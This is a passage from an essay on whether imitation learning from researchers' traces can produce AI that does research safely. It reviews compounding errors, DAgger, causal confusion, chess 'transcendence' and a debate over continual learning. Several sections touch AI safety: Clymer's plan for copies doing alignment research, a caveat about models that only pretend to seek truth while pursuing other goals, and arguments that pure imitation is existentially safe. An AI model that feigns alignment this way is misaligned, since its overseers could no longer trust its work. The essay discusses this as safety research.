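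The pattern also holds with more than fifty examples. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on up to several thousand solutions. Google's smaller Gemma model reached 17% on a set of competition problems after training on human solutions and 23% after training on correct solutions by a larger Gemma. Training on the larger model's solutions that ended in a wrong answer still gave 19%. On school arithmetic problems, training on the wrong-answer solutions gave the highest accuracy, 40%, compared with 29% for human solutions. Many of the wrong-answer solutions contained sound steps and a mistake somewhere. When Chandra and colleagues used solutions that were flawed throughout, accuracy on the competition problems fell to 8%.

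Their explanation is that human writing is too far from what the model would write itself. Before any training, the small Gemma's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on those by the larger Gemma. They tested this by having the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. Paraphrasing raised the small model's accuracy from 17% to 20%. It raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy from 30% to 37%, so for that model the reworded human solutions were better training data than the larger model's own correct solutions, which gave 34%.

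In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) point out that experts skip steps a model needs. For example, an expert may give the result of the quadratic formula without the several lines of working behind it. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy such solutions directly made it worse than it was before training. Mendes and colleagues therefore had the models expand the solutions. For models that reason at length, one copy of the model writes the solution one token at a time, while a second copy that can see the expert's version checks each token and replaces any it rates as unlikely.

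However, a model that is given the conclusion in advance may reach it with a bad argument. Mendes and colleagues changed the loss to discourage this. Training pulls the model towards a copy that sees the whole expert solution, and pushes it away from one that sees only the intermediate results and is therefore prone to skip the reasoning between them. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the method increased the chance of getting at least one right answer in 128 attempts by up to 31%. GPT-4o also had the finished method when it wrote the reasoning for CogTRL, so those traces may well contain the same kind of bad argument.

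The same difficulty arises when models imitate other models. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models learned more from their own solutions than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Any demonstrator that writes very differently from the model being trained may be hard to imitate.

A developer with thousands of recorded research projects would probably have to use a model to rewrite them before training. This makes the safety case harder to assess, because the model could add its own habits to the records. It can add little when it paraphrases an existing argument, but much more when it has to invent the reasoning behind a decision that a scientist never explained, since that reasoning comes mostly from the model.

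### Larger models and whole projects

The same traces can affect models of different sizes quite differently. Training on QwQ's solutions improved Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, but when they repeated it with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, neither showed this improvement. Qwen3-8B and the two models in CogTRL also have fewer than 32 billion parameters, and are far smaller than the models that now do research. Larger models might learn much more from human traces than these experiments suggest.

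Large models might also need research traces less. Without special training, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3 on the AI plans and 64.6 on the materials plans in Kumbhar and colleagues' test, well above the best small model's scores. A large model may already have learned whatever traces teach a small one about planning a study. The traces would then have to supply rarer knowledge, such as when to give up on an idea that still looks promising.

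Karpf, Reth and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Steering*, worked with a much larger model, Kimi 2.6, with about a trillion parameters. Their company, Autopoiesis Sciences, runs an AI research assistant and records how scientists use it, including which results they ignore, which explanations they reject and when they change course. For each real intervention by a scientist, a model wrote a contrasting one about the same problem, for instance settling on an answer where the scientist wanted to keep exploring. The researchers compared Kimi's internal activity on the two to find directions for exploring, working methodically or questioning an assumption. While Kimi works, a controller adds one of these directions to its internal activity without changing its weights.

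Karpf and colleagues report that Kimi then explored for longer and responded more to evidence. A research system built on the method found eight security flaws in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software used on Linux, and directed the design and construction of a ten-foot rocket. These are in some sense whole projects, but they are results of the complete system, and Kimi was already a capable model, so they don't show how much the scientists' records contributed. The method also wasn't imitation learning, because Kimi was never trained to reproduce the scientists' actions.

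The evidence from actual training is thinnest for whole projects. In the tests on ResearchTrails, the model always received the real history up to that point and proposed one step, so it never had to work with the consequences of its own proposal. Gong and colleagues also found that Gemini's predictions stopped improving once it had seen three to five earlier decisions. They think this is because later decisions are less uncertain. Another possible explanation is that a longer list of decisions helps little without the results that explain them.

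In the missing experiment, researchers would fine-tune one copy of a large model on human research traces and leave another copy unchanged. They would give both the same open-ended projects and computing budget, and experts would compare the results without knowing which copy produced them. A third copy, trained on finished papers from the traced projects, would show whether any difference came from the traces themselves. A first attempt wouldn't need new recordings, because Gong and colleagues left most of their 599 traces unused when fine-tuning.

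## Whether a copy can finish long projects and surpass the people it copied

Unlike the models tested on ResearchTrails, an imitator working alone has to continue from its own earlier decisions, including the bad ones, and can end up in situations that none of its demonstrators recorded. A difference between the situations in the training data and those the system meets in use is called distribution shift, and it matters more the longer a project lasts.

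### How mistakes compound

Suppose an imitator makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations its demonstrators met, and a project takes *T* decisions. If each mistake stayed isolated, there would be about ε*T* of them. But a mistake can lead to a situation for which the training data offers no guidance, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at step *t* then spoils that decision and all *T* − *t* decisions after it. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, so the expected loss is at most

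$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the project's length. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general version. Their bound is ε*T*², about twice as large, because it allows for mistakes that cluster at the start of a task, where they do the most damage.

The table shows the effect of a 1% error rate per decision on projects ranging from the length of the median ResearchTrails trace to about the length of the longest.

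| Decisions in the project | Chance of no mistake | Expected mistakes if each stays isolated | Expected decisions lost if the first mistake spoils the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86% | 0.15 | 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | 11 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 13% | 2 | 114 |

An error rate of 0.1% would raise the chance of a flawless 200-decision project to 82% and reduce the expected loss to 19 decisions.

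Few mistakes in research spoil all the work that follows. A coding error found the next morning wastes a day, though test data that leaks into the training set can invalidate months of work. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if an expert taking over right after a mistake could limit the damage to *u*, and the imitator errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches by itself, the total damage over a project of *T* steps is at most *u*ε*T*. This bound grows only in proportion to the project's length, as long as *u* stays small.

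Cloning doesn't control the error rate in situations the imitator reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues showed this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A model cloned from a person's steering kept falling off. More laps of data didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle because it had never seen how to get out of that position.

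Research traces probably have similar gaps. Experienced researchers seldom let test data leak into training data, so their records seldom show anyone discovering a leak and repairing the damage. Code histories also leave out many of the quickest failures.

### Asking the experts again

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary cloning. The developers then let the imitator act, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developers add these answers to the dataset, retrain the imitator on all the data, and repeat. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track.

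DAgger is still imitation, because the expert supplies actions and nobody rewards results. But it requires experts throughout training, and in research their work would be slow. They would have to understand a project that a machine had steered into an odd state, then decide what to do next. Suppose each decision takes an hour and costs $100, roughly the hourly cost of a researcher who costs $200,000 a year. Labelling 1,000 projects of 200 decisions each would cost $20 million a round, or $300 million for 15 rounds, which is close to the $350 million estimated earlier for recording 10,000 researcher-years. Asking experts only about decisions where the imitator is uncertain would cost less. Cohen's variant, in which people take over in unfamiliar situations, is similar.

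### When the length of a project stops mattering

The quadratic bound made cloning look hopeless for long tasks, yet language models trained by next-token prediction write thousands of tokens without falling apart. Foster and colleagues explain how this is possible. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

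The left side is the expert's expected total reward minus the imitator's. *R* is the largest total reward a project can earn, *n* is the number of recorded projects, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could learn. Project length does not appear in the bound, so doubling the number of recorded projects halves it whether a project takes 20 decisions or 2,000.

The older argument starts from the average share of wrong decisions and assumes that each one ruins what follows. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a project. The two histories are identical until the first departure, so this chance is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the imitator's, and the bound needs no extra factor for the project's length. Training with the cloning loss given earlier reduces this chance in proportion to 1/*n*.

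The result is consistent with the table, which shows what follows from a fixed error rate of 1%. Foster and colleagues show that enough traces can lower that rate until any departure is rare over a whole project.

The guarantee requires the total reward to stay bounded as projects get longer, as it would if a project earned 1 for success and 0 for failure. If each step earns its own reward, the shortfall grows in proportion to the project's length, rather than to its square. The model must also use the same weights at every step, as language models do, and be able to represent the expert's policy.

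Researchers don't always act the same way in the same situation, and the guarantee is weaker for experts who vary. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it can take four times as many traces. If each step also earns its own reward, the number of traces needed can again grow with the square of the project's length. The slow rate matters most when the expert's own choices strongly affect the outcome, as when one lucky experiment makes a project succeed.

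In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the amount by which the clone fell short of the expert did not grow as the task got longer, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. Results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut. The experts in the robot and game tests were trained programs that acted on the same kind of information as the clone.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, live experts give no general advantage over recorded ones. A live expert did help DAgger in the racing game, but the model there was a simple linear controller working from a shrunken image of the screen. It probably couldn't represent the way a person steers, so the proof didn't apply. A large language model has far less trouble representing complicated behaviour. In research, it is more likely to struggle because the trace leaves out what the researcher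 was responding to.

### Acting on information the trace leaves out

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. Records of the game show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and that the opened box will always contain the prize.

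When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. In the training data, the choice always came from someone who knew where the prize was, so the model treats its own guess as evidence of the prize's location. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion.

A similar thing could happen in research. Suppose a colleague mentions in conversation that a dataset has bad labels, and the researcher switches to another one. The trace shows only the switch. An imitator trained on many such traces will sometimes switch datasets for no reason, then infer from its own history that the first dataset was faulty, and perhaps report this as a finding.

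The model can avoid this error by treating its own actions as interventions, which carry no information about hidden facts that came before them. In the box game, it would then use P(prize | do(box 1)), which equals one half, instead of P(prize | box 1), which equals 1. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, and under broad conditions its behaviour converges on the expert's. But the calculation requires knowing which facts influenced the expert, and in research nobody has a full list of them.

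Fuller recordings would help, since a trace that includes the colleague's warning leaves nothing out. But more information can also make an imitator worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the driver's recorded actions very well, but on the road the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the model brakes. The same model learns to watch for pedestrians if the dashboard is hidden.

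They also cite results from a realistic driving simulator. A model that received the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99). But when each model drove by itself, the one that received the path travelled about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. So better prediction on held-out traces, one of the measures Gong and colleagues used, doesn't guarantee better work.

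A research version of the brake light could be a new folder called "debug" that researchers open when they distrust a result, before they look for leaked test data. An imitator may learn to look for leaks when there is a debug folder. Working alone, it would have no reason to create the folder, so it would never look.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a common form of the problem, in which an imitator that sees its past actions learns just to repeat the last one. The skill that Claude Opus 5 wrote from ResearchTrails has a fallback rule to expect more of the same. This rule is useful for prediction, but an agent that followed it could spend weeks on a component that didn't matter.

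De Haan and colleagues address the problem by training a network on many guesses about which inputs cause the expert's actions, then asking an expert about the situations where the guesses disagree most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger. They can also run the competing versions and keep the one that earns the most reward. This needs no expert, but it brings selection for results back into training.

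### Beating the demonstrators by voting

If an imitator avoids all these problems and reproduces its demonstrators' choices exactly, can it surpass the best of them? Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board and received no reward for winning. Each learned only from games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

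The models trained on players rated no higher than 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that limit.

The gains appeared only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option with its learned probability, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1, a perfect clone of several equally represented experts can't beat the best of them, because its expected result is their average. At a low temperature, the clone picks the option with the most support among the experts, much like a majority vote.

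Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If three experts are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the chance that at least two are right is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

or about 65%. With 11 experts the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101 it is right 98% of the time. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, voting makes things worse, and a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

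In chess, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The benefit came largely from a few positions where a weak player might blunder. Lowering the temperature also increased how often the model played Stockfish's preferred move, from 23% to 30%.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training data was less varied. Players rated up to 1500 choose more similar moves in common positions than players rated up to 1000, so voting removes fewer individual errors. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000 involves more than random mistakes.

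It isn't obvious which of these cases research resembles. Professional researchers are highly selected, which suggests that research is closer to the case of the model with the highest cap. But their decisions are much noisier than good chess moves, because feedback takes months and luck plays a large part, so there may be a lot of error to average out.

Voting can't remove errors that a whole field shares. Suppose all experts share a false assumption that makes them get a fifth of questions wrong, and each is right 75% of the time on the rest. Their individual accuracy is still 60%, but voting can't raise the group's accuracy above 80%. Voting also discards good ideas that few people have. In the earlier example, where six in ten researchers would run the ablation, a clone at low temperature would always run it and never find the large effect on the second dataset. Zhang and colleagues say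 that lowering the temperature only removes errors, and they don't claim that their models find solutions beyond those of human experts.

A copy can exceed individual demonstrators in other ways. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three: removing noise from a skill, selecting the right skill, and generalising skills. Selection could matter a great deal in research. Zhang and colleagues show that if each expert is good at a different kind of question and guesses at the others, a clone sampled at low temperature can be good at all of them, because the guesses are scattered while the knowledgeable answers agree. A copy of a thousand researchers might therefore handle a single project's statistics like a statistician and its chemistry like a chemist.

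To get above-average work, a developer could also ask the model to continue a project given that the project will succeed. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) identifies a problem with this approach when most of the people in the data are unskilled. An ambitious first step may be the best choice for someone who can follow it through, but most people in the data who took it failed. The model correctly learns that the step predicts failure, so it avoids the step when asked for success.

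### Speed and numbers

An imitator that is no better than its demonstrators at any single decision could still get much more done. If 1,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would complete 10,000 researcher-years of work in a year, assuming the work could be divided among them. In practice they would often have to wait for experiments. If experiments take up 30% of a project and can't go faster, working ten times as fast on the rest makes the whole project only 2.7 times as fast. The 1,000 copies would then do the work of 2,700 people.

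Copies of one model share its errors, so they can't correct them by voting as independent experts can. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, adding copies only makes the majority more likely to choose it. Running many copies is more useful for trying different ideas. An idea that the model proposes once in 500 attempts has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000. Somebody still has to recognise it. A developer who trained further models on the attempts that worked would be selecting for results.

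### When the copy has different abilities

The argument so far has assumed that the imitator could do whatever the demonstrator did. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano considers what happens when it can't. He sees the appeal of an AI that copies its user, because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", and he thinks some common objections can be answered. For example, if a person is too slow or clumsy for a task, the AI could copy a person who has help from another AI.

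His main objection concerns a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. If it always knocks the pile over, it matches the person 5% of the time, whereas if it stacks slowly it never matches, because the person never takes ten seconds. The robot therefore does best on many natural measures of imitation by failing every time.

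The developer wants slow, successful stacking, which appears nowhere in the data. Research has many similar cases. For example, an experienced scientist may glance at a graph and see that an instrument has drifted. A model that reads graphs poorly could detect the drift with a slow numerical test, but the scientist never ran one, so the trace contains no example. The model can more easily copy what the scientist does after failing to notice the drift. Experts also skip steps in Mendes and colleagues' mathematics solutions, which causes a similar problem.

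The mismatch can also waste the model's strengths. A language model can read a thousand papers before it chooses an experiment, but a faithful clone of a human researcher wouldn't, because no person does.

Christiano's answer is to bring back maximisation, by rewarding either good outcomes or actions that a rater judges close to the intended behaviour. Gong and colleagues' second training stage did the latter, with an AI judge as the rater. Christiano calls this a sensible response and the only well-understood one, but he still hopes to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has risks of its own. He also concludes that an imperfect copy isn't guaranteed to avoid things its user wouldn't do, because its behaviour depends on how it approximates a target it can't reach.

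### Copying researchers who are wrong

An imitator may also repeat its demonstrators' bad ideas. This is a particular concern in AI safety research, where there is little agreement about what good work looks like. In *Training AI to do alignment research*, Clymer (2025) attributes a "garbage-in, garbage-out" argument to the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth: if people don't know how to make powerful AI safe, an AI that learns from them will produce plausible but worthless research, and people won't be able to tell.

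Clymer replies that developers should train AIs in the process by which people improve their beliefs, and that people can judge this process without knowing the right answer. He mainly proposes that graders score how well an AI responds to evidence and identifies important uncertainties, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. As a baseline, he suggests pure imitation, in which developers would choose very able and reasonable people with a wide range of views, train models to predict their actions, and let the copies do research and debate for a long time. To the extent that the copies are faithful, trusting them is at least as good as trusting those people to do the same work.

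This partly answers the problem of shared errors. A vote taken today preserves any false assumption that everyone holds, but scientists sometimes discover that their whole field was wrong, usually through a surprising experimental result. Copies that investigate as people do could make such discoveries too, and many copies working quickly could make them sooner.

Discussion also seems to remove some individual errors. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. Agreement between researchers in different pairs rose from 53% before discussion to 68% among the revised judgments made with strong confidence. Part of the rise comes from leaving out the less confident judgments, and researchers can agree and still be wrong. But some of the original disagreements had simple causes,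 such as misreading a proposal.

The baseline depends on copies staying faithful for longer than any recorded project, and compounding errors do the most damage over such long periods. It also needs traces of how people change their minds, which most research records leave out. Clymer adds that the plan fails if the models are already badly misaligned, for example if they only pretend to seek the truth while pursuing something else. To test the models' skill, he proposes that developers withhold everything published after 2020 and check whether the models rediscover later results.

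A critic in the comments replied that the danger is work that looks good but is subtly bad, and that most groups of people given a hard problem eventually drift into doing something else. Faithful copies would presumably drift too. Clymer thinks human researchers would probably succeed given enough time, because institutions tend to correct themselves, but a reader who doubts this has little reason to expect more from copies of those researchers.

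### Models that already exceed experts

Current models can already beat experts at part of the research process. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research. It also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The same coding agent implemented every experiment, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

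The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that reaches the expert's result with half the sequential experimental compute scores 2. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final scores on the problems have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

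This shows that AI systems aren't limited to human performance in experimental design, but not that imitation alone can surpass researchers, because the models were also trained with reinforcement learning. A developer who relied only on imitation would have to match systems that have already outperformed the best of a small group of experts.

Models do less well at choosing what to work on. On the 92 pairs of proposals in TASTE, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. *Measuring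 the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026) found that models' ideas cover a narrower range than human ones and lean in a different direction, so asking one model for many ideas may add less variety than asking more people.

Cloning on research traces might close some of this gap, since models score higher on these tests when they choose as researchers do. But these tests, like the ResearchTrails scores, can't show whether a model has better judgment than the researchers. TasteVal can show this because it scores the results of the experiments.

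## Whether copying can capture how researchers learn over months

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for long projects holds only if the model can represent the expert's policy. This condition is hard to meet when the expert is a researcher, because researchers learn as they work. Someone a year into a project notices things they would have missed at the start, and may think with concepts they didn't have then. The model has to reproduce these changes even though its weights stay fixed after training.

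In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued that no practical imitator can capture how researchers learn over months. In his words, "you can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn", where continual learning means lasting change in what a system knows and can do while it works.

### A frozen copy of a changing learner

Byrnes's standard examples of continual learning are the human brain and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. Each chooses actions and has a rule that permanently changes its weights, or the brain's equivalent, to improve later actions. They can start with almost no skill, become experts, and find strategies that nobody showed them. Byrnes thinks this is very different from keeping track of information. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of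 the 35-year-old expert they might become, and no amount of text in the prompt would turn GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, into GPT-5.

Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learns Atari games by reinforcement learning. Suppose it starts by playing Breakout at random and improves over a million rounds, while a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) learns to predict its moves. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The transformer can fairly easily copy the deep Q-network as it was at any one stage. But if the deep Q-network had kept training, it might have found strategies that appear nowhere in its earlier play. Byrnes expects that the frozen transformer would not find such strategies, even if it could take ten million earlier moves into account at once.

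Gradient descent trains the transformer to predict the deep Q-network's moves, while a different algorithm trains the deep Q-network to score points. Once the transformer's weights are frozen, it has to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the deep Q-network's weights using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes its input. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search all possible programs and find the deep Q-network along with its update rule, but training a transformer finds only the closest match among the functions a transformer can compute.

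Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out. A developer who does that is running the original learning algorithm and is no longer doing imitation learning.

Byrnes has also stated the claim in a testable form. Researchers would train AlphaZero to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, record every stage, and train a transformer on the record. The transformer would then have to continue the improvement to 3500, far above any human, without practising or having its weights changed. Byrnes is confident that it would fail.

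In the human version, a man called Joe spends a month studying introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate Joe before and after that month, but can't imitate the learning in between in a way that would carry over to a subject missing from its training data. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory would pick up the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a field nobody has invented yet. If he is right, a model trained on research traces could learn what researchers do in the first and sixth months of many old projects, and still be unable to get from the first month's work to the sixth's on a new project.

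One reader of the argument built a small counterexample by training a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next, to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The reader trained it on runs of 50 choices, and it kept learning successfully up to the 100th. But the algorithm only has to store how often it tried each machine and what the machine paid on average. A network with frozen weights can evidently imitate learning when what is learned fits in a few numbers. The example doesn't show whether it can do so when what is learned would fill millions of weights.

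Algorithm distillation, which trains transformers on the histories of reinforcement learners, is closer to the Atari example. Byrnes finds the results misleading, because a student that copies its teacher's later, more skilled play will also seem to learn quickly. He compares it to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then winning on the second try with the friend's strategy. A better test would cut off the history while the teacher was still improving and check whether the student surpassed the best play it had seen. Byrnes had read three of these papers and found no such result. A commenter who had offered one of them as a counterexample rechecked its graph and agreed that it didn't show this, though he still thought the paper's tests on unfamiliar tasks might be evidence of real learning.

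### Textbooks and notes

Byrnes proposed an experiment that nobody had run at the time. Developers would train a language model only on text from before linear algebra existed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Most sentences in these textbooks explain concepts such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors in terms of one another. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the textbooks or develop the subject further. A human student couldn't do so on the first day either. But weeks of study change the student's brain, so that sentences that meant nothing start to make sense, whereas the model's weights stay the same as it reads.

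Several commenters replied that a model can write notes for itself, because its output becomes part of its input. It could note, for example, where to look first when a certain kind of bug comes up. Byrnes thinks notes help only a reader who already has the concepts. In his example, an adult from 30,000 BC with a database of facts from 1,000 textbooks could not design a cheaper laser scanner, because the useful facts would be full of terms the person didn't understand, like "pulsed laser" and "beam diameter". Byrnes expects that the model without linear algebra would fail even with the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix.

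A reader commenting on Byrnes's February 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, suggested that adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent almost anything if they took obsessive notes. In response, Byrnes imagined a long line of capable adults from a century before linear algebra, each of whom works for one hour and passes notes to the next. He thinks they would never develop linear algebra, because absorbing the earlier work takes more than an hour, however good the notes are. Wei Dai had described an imitator in much the same way, as a programmer with amnesia.

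Notes look much more useful for ordinary projects than for inventing linear algebra. Much of what a researcher learns in six months is information, such as which dataset has bad labels, which instrument drifts as it warms up, and what a colleague tried last year. A model can write this down and use it later because it already has the concepts. Byrnes's argument applies to the part of research in which people come to think about the problem differently. That part is probably small in most projects, but it may account for a large share of the important results.

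### Serial depth

The longest technical exchange in the discussion was about how many steps of reasoning a transformer can build on top of one another. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer uses the output of the layer below, for that token and earlier ones. Within this process, something computed at layer 7 for the 12th token cannot reach layer 4 for the 72nd. For example, understanding eigenvectors might require understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. If the weights contain none of these concepts, the model has to work them out in order within the fixed number of layers. A longer context lets it work out more things in parallel but does not add layers.

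A commenter pointed out that generating text removes this limit. Each token the model writes is produced from the output of its last layer and fed back into the first. If a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 tokens, the longest possible chain of computation grows from 100 layers to a million. Models that reason at length before answering depend on this.

However, information can return to the bottom of the stack only through the choice of a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations at a single layer may contain thousands of numbers. Byrnes therefore treats the model's written reasoning as an extension of the textbook. For each new token, the model has one pass through the stack to understand the textbook and its own notes well enough to write something useful. If no text could explain eigenvectors to it in one pass, writing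 more text wouldn't help.

The commenter thought that such a text might well exist. Once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation suited to itself. The activations it computes while reading that explanation stay in memory, so an early layer could store a compact representation of the concept there. When processing later tokens, the model could then use this representation much as it uses concepts from its weights. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write such explanations and to try another when one fails. The commenter agreed that current models were bad at this and was unsure whether pretraining would teach it.

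Byrnes says that the model looks at its context "with fresh eyes" at every token. This is slightly too strong, because the computation at a later token can use the results of deep layers at earlier tokens, though only in still deeper layers. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long series of new concepts still has to pass through text. The disagreement then depends on how well words can compress a new concept for a reader with fixed weights. Good definitions spare human students much of the inventor's struggle, although students' brains also change as they read. An experiment with a model that had never seen linear algebra could settle much of this disagreement.

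Another commenter argued that the limit comes from transformers and has little to do with imitation. In one pass, a transformer with *D* layers can carry out at most about *D* successive steps of learning, however it was trained. A network that carries forward a large internal state could in principle learn for much longer. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle but doubts that training would ever find such a learning rule, or that the rule would run on a reasonable amount of compute.

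If the architecture sets the limit, copying is at less of a disadvantage than the argument first suggests. A transformer trained with rewards has the same limit while it works on a project with frozen weights, and Byrnes extends his claim to such models. Copying is at a disadvantage when developers let the weights change during the project, because rewards offer an obvious way to do that, while imitation needs a demonstrator for work that nobody has done before.

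### How much new learning AI research needs

The commenter who defended written explanations also doubted that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. They argued that statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, that models learn these in pretraining, and that many useful discoveries need little beyond them. Byrnes similarly argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about 100 years of reading day and night, could do an eight-hour software task just by recombining what they knew.

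The TasteVal results fit this reply, since models with fixed weights designed machine-learning experiments more efficiently than the recruited experts did. The reply is weaker for AI safety research, the work that Cohen's reader and Clymer most wanted copies to do. Some safety researchers believe their field still lacks the right concepts. If they are right, an imitator that can only recombine existing concepts would be least useful there.

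### Imitating the learning itself

Byrnes had been arguing about this with Cole Wyeth, another AI safety researcher, since 2025. Wyeth had proposed a safety plan that relied on the claim, which Cohen and Hutter also defend, that imitation learning is probably existentially safe. Byrnes objected that pure imitation imposes a "horrific capability tax", because the copy doesn't keep learning as the person does.

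Wyeth agreed that current language models lack efficient continual learning, and expected that someone would have to solve this problem before AI could match people in general and that the solution would probably work for imitators too. Byrnes answered that if developers attach a separate learning process to an imitator, the system eventually becomes only partly a product of imitation, so an argument that imitation is safe no longer covers it. For example, a program that learned Pac-Man by imitating people who are always kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind to them if it continued to learn with the score as its reward.

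But Wyeth wanted to train the system only by imitation, with no separate objective, using better algorithms that copy people faithfully for longer, "including by learning because humans learn". As he and Byrnes came to describe it, training would search a family of learning algorithms for the one that best matches how a person behaves over time. That algorithm would then keep updating itself as the person would, either in its weights or in a very rich internal state. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the family contained something close to human learning.

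He then asked why Wyeth needed a more elaborate plan, since a developer with an accurate, learning copy of Joe could run a million copies at 100 times human speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that imitating anyone faithfully for 1,000 years may be hard, because nobody has lived that long and the right behaviour isn't clear. Wyeth added that running many copies for shorter periods would be safer, but less capable than other systems that are easier to build.

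They also disagreed about AlphaZero. Wyeth thought today's transformers would certainly fail Byrnes's chess test, but that a future imitator could pass it if it had access to the game and played about as many games as AlphaZero did. The writer Gwern Branwen sketched how a language model might do this for Go. The model would write out a position with an estimated value for each point, explore the 14 most promising moves and the replies to them, revise its estimates, and then train on the revised version. Byrnes didn't object to the sketch, because the training changes the model's weights. The model learns from the results of its own search instead of imitating AlphaZero.

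Wyeth's proposal preserves the safety argument in theory, but nobody has built such an algorithm, and it would need records that follow the same people as they learn. Most existing traces are too short and leave out too much. Wyeth also thinks, with less confidence, that occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning might be enough for continual learning. The model would then produce its own training data, and some process would have to select which reasoning is worth keeping.

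### The sealed box

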